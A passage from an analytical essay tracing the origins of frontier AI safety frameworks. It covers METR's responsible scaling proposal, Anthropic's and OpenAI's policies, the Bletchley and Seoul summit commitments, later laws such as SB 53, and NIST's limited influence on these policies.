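METR proposed that a developer should specify which dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, and which protections it would need to contain the risk. The developer would test for early warning signs, be prepared to pause if its protections fell behind, and let outsiders check that it was keeping its promises. METR didn't mention NIST. In a passage it revised in October 2023, METR said it had designed these policies for laboratories rather than policymakers, and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient.

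Anthropic's policy covered all of this in more detail. The company would test a model for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It set the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin before the model became dangerous. If a model triggered them and the protections for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

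One of these tests measured whether a model could act on its own, for example by building a simple computer worm. Anthropic planned to use tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours. A model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks would trigger the next level's requirements. None of these numbers could have come from the AI RMF. Anthropic developed the test in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

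The origins of OpenAI's first framework are harder to trace. The Federation of American Scientists considers it structurally similar to METR's outline, though it uses different terms. But OpenAI already had a comparable process. In an update for the UK summit, OpenAI described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft. Both companies needed the board's approval to release any model above a certain capability level. The board first reviewed GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so it must have existed at least six months before METR published its proposal.

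The board decided only on releases, not training, so it was narrower than a responsible scaling policy. OpenAI said it would use the lessons from the GPT-4 review to design the Preparedness Framework. Mądry (2023), in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, also stressed the company's experience releasing models in stages. The board was a real institution with a capability threshold, although companies like to credit their own experience.

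METR's influence can't be fully separated from the laboratories' own, because ideas could easily have travelled in both directions. ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, so its staff had seen how the companies made release decisions, and the companies had seen what its tests could reveal.

A later change in the policies also resembles METR's proposal. METR suggested that a cautious developer might continue scaling if its competitors' work posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted the alternatives, provided it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic was stricter in 2023, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to pose a catastrophic risk. It allowed an exception only for extreme emergencies, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 adopted rules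 that take competitors into account. They may have drawn on METR's suggestion, but commercial competition would explain the change equally well.

### The summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul

Several of the later developers published their frontier frameworks around the summits' deadlines and credited the governments, which is what we would expect if the summits produced the frameworks.

In September 2023, the UK's technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The UK held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

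The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) described nine kinds of safety practice, six of which matched what many companies had promised the White House that July. The first was "responsible capability scaling", in which a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to particular safeguards at each one, and prepares to pause if the safeguards aren't ready. The UK wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

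This is very close to METR's proposal. The UK presented the paper as an overview of practices that some companies already followed or that researchers were considering, not as its own invention. In its press release, the UK Government said several companies were already putting capability scaling into action. Anthropic's policy was then five weeks old. METR cited a speech by Donelan on responsible scaling, so British ministers and ARC Evals were already discussing the same idea.

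The British government seems to have followed the laboratories and their advisers on substance, but its endorsement still mattered. Google told the OECD that its Frontier Safety Framework follows an approach the UK proposed, although the UK had largely collected that approach from others.

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went further by setting a deadline. Sixteen companies promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They would define thresholds at which a risk was intolerable unless they reduced it, and explain how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

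Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when the summit's commitments were announced, although Google DeepMind had published its first only four days earlier. To help the other companies, the UK Government organised a conference in San Francisco in November 2024 on putting the commitments into practice. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published their frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. By March, METR counted twelve published policies, up from three when the companies made the commitments.

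Microsoft wrote that its framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments, and the dates support this. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all sent the UK descriptions of their safety policies in October 2023, then went more than a year without publishing a frontier framework. All three then published one in the same month. Competition is unlikely to have caused that timing, though it might eventually have pushed them to write one anyway.

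### What Seoul didn't determine

The Seoul commitments explain Microsoft's decision to write a framework much better than they explain its contents. The framework's scoring system closely resembles the one OpenAI had published fourteen months earlier.

| Feature | OpenAI, December 2023 | Microsoft, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | Low, medium, high and critical | Low, medium, high and critical |
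| Timing of scores | Before and after safeguards | Before and after safeguards |
| Limit for release | Medium, after safeguards | Medium, after safeguards |

None of these details appears in the Seoul text. A four-level risk scale is common, but the combination of two sets of scores with the same cut-off is more distinctive. Microsoft doesn't credit OpenAI for it. The two companies had already run a safety board together, so Microsoft could easily have learned how OpenAI's system worked.

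The other late frameworks also suggest that the Seoul text had limited influence on their contents. Of the nine policies METR counted beyond the original three, six had capability thresholds and only four set conditions for halting development. Omitting capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the promise, because the Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. Omitting conditions for halting development is harder to reconcile with a promise not to develop a model whose risks the company can't control.

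The wording of the commitments also helps explain why the later developers didn't turn to the AI RMF. The Seoul text lists existing best practices that follow the eight White House commitments in order, from red teaming to using AI for the world's greatest challenges. But it shortens the White House item on information sharing and common standards to "work toward information sharing" and omits the reference to the AI RMF. Elsewhere in the text, companies promised to take account of "international standards".

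The governments had an obvious reason to leave NIST out, since the AI RMF is American guidance and the signatories included companies from South Korea, China, France and the United Arab Emirates. As a result, the agreement that led most developers to write a frontier framework gave them no particular reason to consult NIST.

### Laws that came later

Anthropic published its policy two years before California enacted SB 53, so the law can't explain it directly. Frameworks caused by legislation should appear after the laws or use legal definitions. Legal influence is easy to see only in later documents, such as Microsoft's 2026 revision and OpenAI's separate compliance framework.

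However, companies may have acted in anticipation of regulation. Anthropic's first policy credited METR and emerging policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. The companies that made the White House commitments intended them to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. METR hoped that voluntary policies would give the world practice for later rules. A developer that expects regulation has a good reason to establish a workable model first, because legislators may copy it. This motive is hard to test because an expectation of regulation can't be dated the way a law can.

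Legislators later used the companies' model. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, noted that a draft of the EU Code of Practice required developers to have a framework with essentially the same core elements as the voluntary policies. SB 53 built on the same practice. At first, the companies' policies mainly influenced the law, and the laws then shaped how companies revised those policies.

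### What developers wanted from NIST

AI companies also tried to influence NIST. Microsoft commented on drafts of the AI RMF, and Anthropic says it contributed research insights to the Playbook. Wei and colleagues report that Anthropic had also been submitting comments to NIST on other subjects.

Anthropic's most ambitious request was in *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), which asked Congress to give NIST $15 million more than in fiscal year 2023 and 22 additional positions, which would have doubled its AI staff. These totals included the $5 million and roughly 11 positions that NIST had already requested.

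Anthropic mainly wanted NIST to measure AI systems. It proposed that NIST catalogue existing tests, check whether they were scientifically valid and design better ones. It also suggested a voluntary testing service for language models, similar to NIST's long-running evaluation of facial recognition software, so that developers could find risks before release and compare their results. Further work on the AI RMF came last on Anthropic's list of seven projects.

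These priorities fit the policy Anthropic wrote for itself five months later. Anthropic needed reliable tests to know when a model had reached a threshold, and good tests were scarce. It had less need for general advice on organising risk management. In March 2025, it made a similar request to the White House, asking for NIST to develop national security evaluations with AI developers (Anthropic, 2025).

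Anthropic presented its proposal to increase NIST's funding as simpler than a new federal agency or a pause in AI development, which might suggest that it preferred a better-funded standards agency to a regulator. But it also argued that good measurement was a prerequisite for effective regulation, and it described the funding as a complement to other policies. Wei and colleagues found that Google DeepMind also supported funding for NIST, as the centre of a system in which other agencies would regulate their own sectors. They found no such statement from OpenAI, but they searched for only nine hours and could easily have missed one.

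None of these requests shows that NIST adopted a company's ideas, and neither does membership in the AI safety consortium that NIST launched in February 2024. The consortium had more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Companies and NIST can advise each other through a consortium, so membership doesn't show who influenced whom. The consortium also started too late to affect the first frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI.

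### NIST's guidance on misuse

NIST came closest to writing its own frontier safety framework in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which it published as a draft in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The draft covers models that could help someone build a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. NIST advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan how to manage the risk, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, and make sure the risk is under control before release.

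NIST's draft is much closer to the frontier frameworks than the AI RMF is. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks with most of these steps before NIST released the draft, so they can't have copied it. NIST could have learned from their frameworks.

The order of events doesn't prove that the companies influenced NIST's guidance. Both could have drawn on METR's work, or on older practice in computer security, where people routinely plan for attackers and thieves. A credit in the guidance would be better evidence, as would a change between the two drafts that followed a company's comments.

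The draft could also have influenced the frameworks published in February 2025, but Microsoft's shows no sign of it. Microsoft's framework cites NIST on security but does not cite the draft on misuse, the NIST document most relevant to the subject.

In January 2025, Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, still hoped that NIST would contribute more. He argued that developers define their capability thresholds too loosely and inconsistently. He wanted a standards body, such as NIST or ISO, to draw up a common list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Outsiders could then more easily check whether a model was approaching a threshold. Pistillo credited NIST's Generative AI Profile with some early work on identifying dangerous capabilities, but the common measures he wanted did not yet exist.

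### Vocabulary, company programmes and frontier policies

NIST's influence varies so much between different parts of a company's work that a single verdict would be misleading.

| Part of the company's work | Evidence of influence from the AI RMF | Other likely sources |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Strong at Microsoft; strong but brief at Google | Ordinary management language |
| Company-wide programmes | Moderate at Microsoft; limited at Google | Older internal rules, new laws and customers' demands |
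| Frontier policies | Very weak | METR, other developers and the Seoul commitments |

Vocabulary spreads easily because it costs a company almost nothing, and Microsoft even used a version of NIST's verbs in its first frontier framework.

The best evidence that the AI RMF has influenced company-wide programmes is still Microsoft's rebuilt Responsible AI Standard. Google's risk taxonomy is the next best evidence, but it is considerably weaker. There is no comparable account of OpenAI, Anthropic or Amazon building an internal programme on the AI RMF.

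The NIST AI RMF may have indirectly affected how Microsoft tests and releases its most capable models, even though it had no visible part in how the company decides when such a model is too dangerous. Microsoft's frontier framework adds special requirements only for models rated high or critical. Models rated low or medium can go ahead under the rules of the company's general responsible AI programme, which draws more on NIST. All of Microsoft's frontier models also remain subject to that programme for other risks, such as bias.
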